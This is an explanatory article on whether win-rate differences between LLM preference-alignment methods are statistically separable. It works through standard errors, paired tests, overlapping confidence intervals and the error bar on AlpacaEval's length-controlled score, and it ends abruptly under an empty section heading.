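# When differences in win rate between LLM alignment methods are not statistically separable

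## How alignment methods are scored by win rate

An alignment method trains a language model on preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person or another model preferred. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods since 2023, and they usually evaluate a new one by its win rate against a fixed baseline. The trained model answers a fixed list of prompts, and a second language model, the judge, decides for each prompt whether that answer beats the baseline's. The judge is usually a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Using a model as the judge costs far less than asking people. One run of AlpacaEval 2, a popular benchmark of this type, takes less than three minutes and under $10 of OpenAI credits, according to *AlpacaEval*, the project's documentation page on PyPI. However, competing methods often score within a percentage point or two of each other, and a score from a few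 hundred prompts has an error of about that size, so a table that ranks five methods may provide no good evidence for their order.

### Preference data and training objectives

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but can't reliably follow instructions. Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to assign higher probability to good example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

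Preference training normally comes second. Each training record holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on these records, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization and the many methods like it skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) writes eight of these methods in one notation, which makes their differences easy to see.

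Most of the methods score an answer by its log-ratio r: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen reference model (usually the SFT model). Write r_w for the preferred answer and r_l for the rejected one. The constant β scales the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Four methods have a pairwise objective, meaning that the preference part of the loss uses only the gap between the two scores:

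- DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) minimizes −log σ(βr_w − βr_l), which shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead.
- IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) minimizes (r_w − r_l − 1/(2β))², so training aims at a gap of fixed size and gains nothing by widening it further.
- SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and subtracts a margin from the gap.
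- ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) compares the log-odds of the two answers, log(π/(1 − π)), and in its original form adds the SFT loss so that a single training stage does both jobs.

The other five have a pointwise objective, which scores each answer separately:

- NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, with an extra term that stops the preferred score from growing without limit.
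- Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) pulls the preferred score towards 1/(2β) and the rejected score towards −1/(2β), on top of a DPO-style term.
- APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization Zero) minimizes −σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l), which pushes one score up and the other down, each on its own.
- ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) does much the same with log-odds, and like ORPO it originally included the SFT loss.
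- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs no pairs at all: it takes single answers with a label of good or bad and compares each one's score with a reference point.

Gorbatovski and colleagues leave out KTO, but it matches their description of a pointwise method. Cal-DPO is a slightly awkward fit because its first term is a gap.

A small example shows how pairwise and pointwise losses differ. Suppose the scaled scores are 1 for the good answer and −1 for the bad one. The gap is 2 and the DPO loss is 0.13. If training lowers both scores by 3, to −2 and −4, the gap and the DPO loss stay the same, even though the model has become less likely to produce the good answer. A pointwise loss of ASFT's form would rise from 0.63 to 2.15 with the same change in scores.

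### One judged comparison

An example in the AlpacaEval documentation compares GPT-4, the evaluated model, with GPT-4 Turbo, a later and stronger version that serves as the baseline. The prompt is "How did US states get their names?" The software shuffles the two models' answers, because judges tend to favor one position, and shows them to the judge under the neutral labels m and M. The judge ranked M first, explaining that it had more detail, more examples and a clearer structure with bold headings. M was the baseline, so GPT-4 scored 0 on this prompt.

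The default judge in AlpacaEval 2 outputs a single token naming the better answer, with no explanation, and the software records that token's probability. If the judge assigns a 70% probability to the evaluated model's answer, the prompt contributes 0.7, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would contribute 1. Two identical answers get half a point each. The raw win rate is the average over all prompts, expressed as a percentage, so scores of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0 on four prompts give 55%.

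The baseline therefore scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%. A small open model will normally score far below 50% against GPT-4 Turbo, even if its training succeeded. Readers usually compare two alignment methods indirectly, by looking at each method's win rate against the baseline.

### Three benchmarks

The oldest of the three common set-ups is summarization. Reddit users often end a long post with a summary headed "TL;DR", and researchers collected such posts into a dataset. The trained model summarizes a post, and the judge compares its summary with the human-written reference. Papers often use only a few hundred posts. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 500 to test methods on a 3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

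*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2 as a fixed set of 805 general instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The benchmark yields two scores, the raw win rate and a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Length control is meant to stop models from gaining points by being wordy. When Dubois and colleagues compared the baseline model with its own ordinary answers, its raw win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

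Arena-Hard is designed to test models on harder questions. LMSYS, the group that ran the public voting site Chatbot Arena, describes how it built the benchmark in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). It sorted 200,000 user queries into more than 4,000 topics, and language models rated the prompts on seven criteria, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. LMSYS then kept 250 topics with an average score of at least 6 out of 7 and randomly drew two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

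The scoring differs from AlpacaEval's as well. The baseline is an older model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the GPT-4 Turbo judge writes its own answer to the prompt before comparing the two models' answers. It then picks one of five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", so a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, which gives 1,000 judgments per model. LMSYS fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which assigns each language model a strength and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths. LMSYS then converts the strengths back into win rates against the baseline.

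### The error on a win rate

Researchers use these 805 instructions to estimate how a model would do on instructions of this kind in general, including ones that no benchmark contains. Dubois and colleagues therefore define the win rate as the judge's expected output over a probability distribution of instructions. The average over the 805 instructions is an estimate of that value, and another 805 drawn from the same distribution would have given a somewhat different number.

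The standard error (SE) of a win rate is the standard deviation that the estimate would show over repeated samples of prompts. It can be estimated from one sample as the standard deviation of the scores on single prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts, n. When every verdict is yes or no and the win rate is p, this equals √(p(1 − p)/n). A win rate of 25% on 805 prompts therefore has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/805) = 0.0153, or about 1.5 percentage points. The table in the AlpacaEval documentation gives a similar figure for the model alpaca-7b, which has a win rate of 26.5% and a standard error of 1.5.

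When the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error is smaller or unchanged. For example, if the judge gives the evaluated model a 0.85 probability of winning on a quarter of the prompts and 0.05 on the rest, the average is still 25%, but the standard error falls to 1.2 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. A summarization test with 500 posts and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points.

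A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 22.0% to 28.0% for the 25% example. The 95% means that if researchers repeatedly drew new prompts and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. For Arena-Hard, LMSYS computes its intervals by bootstrapping instead of using a formula. The software randomly resamples the existing judgments, with repeats allowed, and recomputes all the scores. It does this 100 times and uses the spread of the results to set the intervals.

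A significance test starts from a hypothesis, such as "the true win rate is 27%" or "these two methods are equally good", and measures how surprising the data would be if it were true. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed. If the observed win rate is 25% on 805 yes-or-no verdicts, the hypothesis of 27% has a p-value of about 0.20, meaning that about one sample in five would differ from 27% by at least that much through chance alone. The hypothesis of 30% has a p-value of about 0.002. By convention, researchers reject a hypothesis when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.20 does not mean that the hypothesis is 20% likely, nor does it prove the hypothesis true.

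Treating the prompts as a random sample is an idealization for AlpacaEval, whose developers assembled the instructions from five existing collections without drawing them at random from an identifiable population. Arena-Hard comes closer because its last step was a random draw, though from topics that LMSYS had already filtered for difficulty. For both benchmarks, the standard error accounts for a change to other prompts of the same sort, but not for a change to the prompts of, say, programmers or doctors.

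AlpacaEval's developers checked the first version of the benchmark for statistical power, the chance that a test finds a difference that exists. Using paired t-tests, which compare two models prompt by prompt, they found that 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models at p < 0.05. But win rates on that leaderboard ranged from 15% to 95%. Alignment methods that start from the same SFT model have much closer win rates, and a sample easily large enough to distinguish GPT-4 from a 7-billion-parameter model may be far too small to distinguish these methods.

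### AlpacaEval 2 in 2026

AlpacaEval 2 no longer serves as a public ranking of the best models, and its leaderboard includes no frontier model from 2026. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the last official leaderboard file to December 27, 2024, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a change to the project's repository on the same day. Small changes to the code continued until August 9, 2025, according to OpenTrain AI's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which tracks implementations of the method.

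On March 26, 2026, OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 Turbo version that AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both used as a judge, along with Arena-Hard's baseline model, according to the company's *Deprecations* list. Saved answers can still serve as a baseline, but new verdicts have to come from another judge. OpenAI also plans to retire the common substitutes, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on January 14, 2027. A score from a new judge can be compared with the other scores in the same table but not, strictly, with the old leaderboard.

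Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2 to compare training methods on small open models. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a new reward for a model's reasoning and add it to DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They compare this method with plain DAPO and DPO on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their method has the highest length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all five models. Its lead over the better of the other two methods ranges from 0.02 to 1.48 points, while the binomial formula, which counts each comparison as a win or a loss, gives standard errors of 0.8 to 1.5 points for scores at those levels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three methods score 16.82%, 16.85% and 16.87%.

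## What overlapping confidence intervals say about a difference

Two methods are separable at the 5% level if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. Published tables usually give each method its own interval instead, and a common shortcut is to treat overlap between two intervals as evidence that the methods perform equally well. Overlap is the wrong test, because two 95% intervals can overlap noticeably even when the difference between the scores is significant at the 5% level. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, call the results for their 3-billion-parameter models on general instructions "statistically similar" because the intervals overlap.

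### The standard error of a difference

Suppose that methods A and B have win rates with standard errors SE_A and SE_B. A new sample of prompts would change both win rates, and usually the difference between them as well. The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation r multiplied by both standard errors. The standard error of the difference is therefore:

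SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two methods' scores over the prompts. It is positive if A and B tend to win on the same prompts, and negative if one tends to win where the other loses. If both standard errors are 1.5 points, SE_diff is 2.1 points at r = 0 and 1.5 points at r = 0.5. SE_diff reaches 3.0 points, the sum of the two errors, only at r = −1.

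Checking for overlap amounts to always assuming that the two estimates have a correlation of r = −1. Two 95% intervals are separate only if the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), whereas a significance test requires a gap of just 1.96 × SE_diff. SE_diff is never larger than SE_A + SE_B, so the difference is always significant when the intervals do not overlap, but it may or may not be significant when they do.

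Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, reached the same conclusion for independent estimates. Compared with the standard test, the overlap method rejects less often when there is no difference, and it misses more of the differences that exist. Schenker and Gentleman advise against using it for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better procedure. That exception rarely applies to a win-rate table, because the standard errors of the two win rates are enough for a test that assumes r = 0.

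### How much overlap a significant difference allows

When the two errors are equal and independent, SE_diff is √2, or 1.41, times the error of one score. If the 95% intervals just touch, the gap between the scores is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 times the error of one score. Dividing the gap by SE_diff gives the test statistic z = 3.92/1.41 = 2.77, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. A reader who requires that the intervals not overlap is therefore testing at roughly the 0.6% level, probably without knowing it. Similarly, in simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, 95% intervals for two samples with the same true mean overlapped 99.5% of the time.

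Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, offer psychologists a better rule for independent groups. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the intervals overlap by no more than about half the average arm, where an arm is the distance from an estimate to one end of its interval. The rule works when both samples have at least 10 members and neither arm is more than twice as long as the other.

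Another remedy is to draw shorter intervals, so that touching ends correspond to p = 0.05. If the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, each arm must be 1.96 × 1.41/2 = 1.39 standard errors long, which gives an interval of about 83%. The ecology simulations supported 84%. *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means* (Goldstein and Healy, 1995) proposes intervals of this type for cases such as school performance, where each reader wants to compare a different few schools. No single confidence level is right for every pair, so the method keeps the average false-positive rate across pairs at the required level. For instance, if one standard error is twice the other, the correct confidence level is 86%.

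Correlation between the two win rates matters far more. At r = 0.5, the correct confidence level falls to about 67%, which is nearly one standard error either side. Even 83% intervals would then overlap for many pairs of methods whose difference is significant under a proper test.

### DPO and ASFT on 500 posts

In the TL;DR summarization test of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the model trained with DPO beat the human-written summaries of 500 Reddit posts 91.2% of the time, and the model trained with ASFT beat them 87.2% of the time. The binomial formula gives standard errors of 1.27 and 1.49 points. The 95% intervals are therefore 88.7% to 93.7% for DPO and 84.3% to 90.1% for ASFT, which overlap by 1.4 points.

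With r = 0, the standard error of the difference is √(1.27² + 1.49²) = 1.96 points. The 4.0-point gap therefore gives z = 2.04 and p = 0.04, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Taken alone, the pair is separable at the 5% level even though the two intervals overlap. The half-arm rule gives nearly the same result, since the overlap of 1.4 points is 52% of the average arm, just over the rule's limit of half.

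Both methods tied on 1.0% of posts, so counting a tie as half a win leaves the gap at 4.0 points and raises z only to 2.11.

This is still weak evidence that DPO summarizes better than ASFT. The interval nearly includes zero, and Cumming and Finch warn against drawing very different conclusions from p-values such as 0.04 and 0.07. ASFT also had the lowest win rate of the eight methods in the test, and picking out the lowest score after seeing the table involves many implicit comparisons, which call for a stricter threshold. The example shows only that the overlap didn't justify calling the two scores equal.

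### Paired analysis

Both models summarized the same 500 posts, so r = 0 is an assumption of convenience. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. The analyst subtracts B's score from A's on each prompt to get a difference d_i, then treats the n differences as a single sample:

SE_paired = √(Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

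Here d̄ is the average difference. This gives the same result as the formula with r, without a separate estimate of r. The difference is zero on any prompt that both methods win or both lose, so the variation in prompt difficulty that the methods share cancels out.

Miller also explains what limits the gain. A model's score on a prompt is its expected score plus a random part that would change if the model answered again. The random parts are independent between two models, so only the expected scores can be correlated. Suppose verdicts are yes or no and a method's chance of winning varies evenly from 0 to 1 over the prompts. The expected scores then have a variance of 1/12 and the random parts add 1/6, so even two methods with identical chances on every prompt would have scores with a correlation of only 1/3. Averaging several answers per prompt would raise the correlation.

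When the standard errors are equal, r = 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. Because of an arithmetic error, Miller's example gives a smaller reduction, from 1/6 to 1/9. The two variances of 1/12 add up to 1/6, and subtracting twice the covariance (2 × 1/24) leaves 1/12.

For DPO and ASFT, r = 0.5 would reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.96 to 1.39 points. The gap would still be 4.0 points, but z would rise to 2.87 and p would fall to 0.004. DPO alone would have won on about 35 posts and ASFT alone on about 15, while on the other 450 both would have won or both would have failed to win. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the 50 posts where the outcomes differed and checks whether a 35-to-15 split would be plausible if each method were equally likely to win each of them. It gives z = 20/√50 = 2.83.

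The published percentages also limit the possible values of r. DPO failed to win on 44 posts and ASFT on 64. If no post is in both groups, the outcomes differ on 108 posts and r is −0.12. If all 44 of DPO's failures are among ASFT's 64, the outcomes differ on 20 posts and r is 0.81.

| Correlation r | Posts with different outcomes | SE of the difference (points) | 95% interval for the difference (points) | z | p |
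|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 (lowest possible) | 108 | 2.07 | −0.1 to 8.1 | 1.93 | 0.053 |
| 0 | about 97 | 1.96 | 0.2 to 7.8 | 2.04 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | about 49 | 1.39 | 1.3 to 6.7 | 2.87 | 0.004 |
| 0.81 (highest possible) | 20 | 0.88 | 2.3 to 5.7 | 4.56 | below 0.001 |

Cumming and Finch argue that separate intervals are irrelevant for paired data, because the margin of error on the difference can be anything from almost zero to about twice the margin on one score. That is slightly too pessimistic for this pair, since win rates near 90% leave little room for a negative correlation. But the table supports their main point, because the same two win rates are compatible with both a borderline result and an overwhelming one.

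### How large the correlation is likely to be

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, question by question. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which implies an r near 0.5. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six open models on the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions. The standard error of the difference was 1.28 points paired and roughly 1.6 unpaired, which implies an r nearer 0.4.

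Pairing does not always change the conclusions. In Mandujano Reyes's data, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed at p < 0.05 whether or not the test was paired. In one of these pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 29.1% and Yi-6B scored 25.3%. Their 95% intervals overlap by about 0.7 points, but the difference is significant in both tests, with z of about 2.3 unpaired and about 3.0 paired.

Both studies used questions with correct answers, so they do not directly show how large r is for win rates against a baseline. There are good reasons to expect it to be positive, however. Each method's score on a prompt depends partly on the baseline's answer, which is the same for both methods. If the human reference for a Reddit post is poor, DPO and ASFT will probably both beat it. As a rough model, suppose that the quality of A's, B's and the baseline's answers varies independently and by the same amount,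 and that the judge responds to the gap in quality between a method's answer and the baseline's. The baseline then supplies half the variance of each gap, so the two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. Turning the gaps into yes-or-no verdicts loses information, which lowers r to 1/3 if quality is normally distributed and both win rates are 50%. Methods that start from the same SFT model probably also succeed and fail on similar prompts, which would raise r.

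A fixed baseline has a drawback too. Wang points out that when two models are very similar to each other but very different from the reference model, their scores against the reference will have wide intervals even though the difference between the two models varies little. Alignment methods on a small open model fit this description well when the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo. The interval on each win rate describes the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, which is rarely the comparison the paper is about.

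### Missing verdicts

Readers need the verdicts on individual prompts to compute r, but tables contain averages. The TL;DR results give each method's percentage of wins, ties and losses but not which posts it won. This problem is common, and Chandrahas (2026) faced it when reanalyzing a table of nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, for *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas built a list of ones and zeros for each model that matched its accuracy and ran unpaired tests. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Chandrahas treats three as an upper limit because the models' scores are probably positively correlated, which would give a paired test more power.

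The same reasoning applies to alignment tables. If r is positive, the unpaired test is conservative, so any difference that passes it would also pass a paired test, and some that fail it might pass too. Miller asks researchers to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models. This would take little extra work, since the judge has already produced every verdict.

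### Related prompts

The formulas so far treat prompts as independent draws. If a benchmark contains groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage, a second prompt from the same group adds less information than a new prompt from elsewhere. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding a term for every pair of different prompts i and j in the same group:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

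Here s_i is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the overall average. If the scores within a group tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

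A simpler formula applies when every group has m prompts. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores on two prompts from the same group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested what happens when analysts ignore this, using sets of 100 math problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation over repeated draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

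Preference benchmarks are less clustered. Arena-Hard has two prompts from each of 250 topics, so a correlation of 0.2 between prompts on the same topic would increase the standard error by only about 10%. Its two judgments per prompt matter more. If their correlation is 0.6, treating all 1,000 judgments as independent understates the standard error by about a fifth.

To compare two methods, the analyst applies the clustered formula to the paired differences instead of the raw scores. This mostly removes the effect of topics that are hard for both methods but keeps the effect of topics that favor one of them. The approach needs a fair number of clusters. Qiu also tried the bootstrap version of clustering, which resamples whole templates. With 10 templates, the intervals still covered the true score only 85% of the time. AlpacaEval's five source collections would therefore be too few to serve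 as clusters.

### What the brackets contain

All of these calculations need a standard error, but tables do not always make clear whether they report one. Miller recommends printing one standard error in parentheses, as in "25.0 (1.5)". Other papers print the 95% bounds, or the standard deviation over several training runs with different random seeds. That standard deviation is a different quantity because, as Wang notes, repeated runs on the same questions do not measure the error from the choice of questions.

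Gorbatovski and colleagues report uncertainty in two ways in the same row of a table. DPO on Llama 3.1 8B has a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.0 (1.18), under the heading "std", and an Arena-Hard score of 17.5 (−1.8, 1.8), under the heading "CI". The 1.18 must be a standard error, because the standard deviation of single verdicts would be more like 30 or 40 points. The 95% interval for AlpacaEval is therefore ±2.3 points, wider than the ±1.8 for Arena-Hard even though 1.18 is the smaller number.

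Some reported errors are harder to explain. On Mistral 7B, the same paper gives length-controlled win rates of 24.52 (0.06) for IPO and 23.05 (0.10) for SimPO. If the values in parentheses were ordinary standard errors, the 1.47-point gap would have a z of about 12.6. The corresponding errors for Llama 3.1 8B, with similar scores on the same 805 prompts, are around 0.8, which would give the same gap a z of 1.3. Readers would need to know how the smaller errors arose before relying on them.

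If a chart's error bars show one standard error and just fail to overlap, the means are two standard errors apart. For independent scores, z is then only 1.41 and p about 0.16. Cumming and Finch's rule for such bars requires a gap of about one standard error between them. Standard-error bars can therefore be clearly apart when a difference is not significant, while 95% intervals can overlap when it is. In the survey reported in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, 473 published researchers adjusted a chart until two means looked just significantly different. Many did not properly distinguish the two types of bar, or did not realize that it matters whether the data are paired.

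### When the normal approximation fails

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which approximates the distribution of an average well only if the sample is large enough. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, tested this approximation on simulated data with known success rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely, as did intervals for paired and unpaired comparisons of two models.

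Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no minimum sample size. The approximation's accuracy depends on the win rate as well as the number of prompts, and it is worst near 0% and 100%. A model that wins all 50 of its comparisons has an estimated standard error of zero, which would imply certainty. If it wins 49, the interval runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval contains every win rate that a test would not reject when the standard error is calculated from that rate. For 49 wins out of 50, it runs from 89.5% to 99.6%.

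For DPO's 91.2% win rate on 500 posts, the Wilson interval is 88.4% to 93.4%, close to the normal interval of 88.7% to 93.7%. The choice of interval matters more for weak models on hard benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter SFT model of Gorbatovski and colleagues scored 1.4% on Arena-Hard, equivalent to seven wins in 500, for which the normal interval is 0.4% to 2.4% and the Wilson interval is 0.7% to 2.9%.

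The number of prompts in a paired comparison can be misleading, because only prompts on which the two methods' outcomes differ affect McNemar's test. Suppose two similar methods differ on just 11 of 500 prompts and A wins 9 of them. The normal approximation gives p = 0.035, but the exact test gives p = 0.065, the probability that 11 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2.

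## How the length-controlled score gets its error bar

A test for a difference between win rates is reliable only if the standard errors are accurate. The standard error of a raw win rate is calculated directly from the spread of the judge's verdicts. The length-controlled (LC) win rate comes from a regression, and the standard error that papers report with it appears to ignore the uncertainty in the regression's coefficients. The reported error is therefore usually too small, in some published results by a factor of ten or more.

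### The regression

Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model m to the baseline b on prompt x:

q = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Here σ is the logistic function again, ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of ΔL over the prompts. The sum in the brackets is the log-odds of a win, and it has three terms:

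- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is m's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term is a coefficient φ times the standardized length difference, after a tanh function has squeezed that difference into the range from −1 to 1. The curve flattens at both ends, so going from very long to extremely long changes the prediction little.
- The instruction term uses γ_x, which measures how difficult prompt x is for the baseline. The coefficient ψ_m − ψ_b sets how strongly m's chances depend on that difficulty.

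All three terms change sign when the two models are swapped and are zero when a model is compared with its own answers. The LC score therefore has the same symmetry as the raw win rate.

One model's verdicts are not enough to estimate each prompt's difficulty, because there is only one verdict per prompt. The developers therefore fitted a joint regression to all of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. They kept the resulting 805 difficulty values, γ_x, and now treat them as known, so the software estimates only θ, φ and ψ for each new model. Adding a model leaves earlier scores unchanged, but the difficulty values gradually become dated.

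The software also regularizes the fit by adding a penalty on large coefficients to the loss. It sets the strength of the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the regression on four-fifths of the data, checking the predictions on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been held out once.

A weak penalty on φ makes one form of cheating less effective. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except for good answers of about the baseline's length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short length of the answers and predict many wins at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

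To get the LC score, the software sets ΔL to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predictions over the n prompts:

LC win rate = 100 × (1/n) × Σ σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

### An example with three prompts

Suppose the fitted coefficients are −1 for the model term, 0.5 for the length term and 1 for the instruction term, and the evaluated model's answers are all longer than the baseline's.

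| γ_x | Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted win probability | Prediction at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 31.7% | 26.9% |
| −1 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| Average | | | 36.4% | 29.6% |

On the first prompt, for example, the log-odds are −1 + 0.38 + 1 = 0.38, which the logistic function converts to 59.4%. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0, which gives 50%. Length control lowers this model's score by 6.8 points. The length difference on the third prompt is twice that on the first, but it adds only slightly more to the log-odds because of the tanh.

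### What length control improved

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be concise or detailed. They measured the standard deviation of each model's score across three prompt styles as a percentage of its mean score. On average, this fell from 25% for the raw win rate to 10% for the LC win rate. The documentation on PyPI gives a drop from about 21% to about 6%, so the size of the reduction depends on the version of the calculation.

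The open model Mixtral had raw win rates from 13.7% to 24.6% depending on the style, but its length-controlled win rates stayed between 23.0% and 23.7%. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 18.2% for concise answers to 30.3% for detailed ones. That may be reasonable, since a concise answer can leave out things the user needed.

Length control also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the two correlations are not statistically separable. The rankings also cover a wide range of models, so a high correlation is little help in comparing two training methods that are one point apart.

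Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard for this purpose because its human voters may also reward length and formatting. LMSYS (2024) later added a similar control to the Arena's regression, using answer length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists.

Dubois and colleagues also compared two simpler corrections. One averages the win rate separately over the prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. They correlated with the Arena at 0.95 and 0.96, and both were more sensitive than the LC score to requests for long or short answers. The first was also far easier to cheat, because the truncation trick raised it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the LC score.

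### Two standard errors with different contents

The documentation on PyPI defines the error of the raw win rate as the ordinary standard error of an average, which is the standard deviation of the judge's preferences (normalized by n − 1) divided by √n. This error, SE_raw, reflects all variation between verdicts, including variation from the difficulty of the prompts and from chance differences in the answers. If the prompts are drawn independently, it measures the full error from the choice of prompts.

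*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, a paper that used the benchmark to test new training losses, adds a clue about the LC score. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the library's error for both scores as the standard error of the mean. For the LC score, the values to average are the predictions at equal length, q_i, with average q̄, so the natural formula is:

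SE_LC = 100 × √(Σ(q_i − q̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

The published numbers fit this formula well and are hard to reconcile with a full sampling error. The formula treats the fitted predictions as observations. It includes the variation in predicted difficulty between prompts but omits the uncertainty in θ, φ and ψ, which would all change if the researchers drew another 805 prompts. It also omits the error in the γ values, each based on roughly 120 verdicts.

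Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model wins 25% of its comparisons and neither length nor difficulty predicts which ones. The regression then gives every prompt a 25% chance of a win, so the predictions have no spread and SE_LC is zero. But the 25% still comes from 805 verdicts, and if each verdict is a yes or no, the true standard error of the win rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

SE_LC is too small in ordinary cases too. Ignoring the penalties, a logistic regression with a model term makes the average prediction equal the average verdict. If φ is known to be zero, the LC and raw win rates are therefore equal in every sample of prompts, so their true standard errors are the same. SE_LC would still be smaller than SE_raw, because predictions vary less than verdicts. If the 805 prompts divided evenly into the three types in the example above, SE_LC would be 0.55 points, while SE_raw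 would be 1.70 points for yes-or-no verdicts with an average of 36.4%.

SE_LC, the smaller number, is also the wrong standard error for a researcher who cares only about these 805 prompts. That researcher could ignore the variation in difficulty between prompts, since the prompts would never change. The coefficients would still be uncertain, because the model could have given different answers. SE_LC includes the variation in difficulty but leaves out the uncertainty in the coefficients. If the prompts count as a sample, as they do in Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, the standard error should include both.

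### Llama and Mistral

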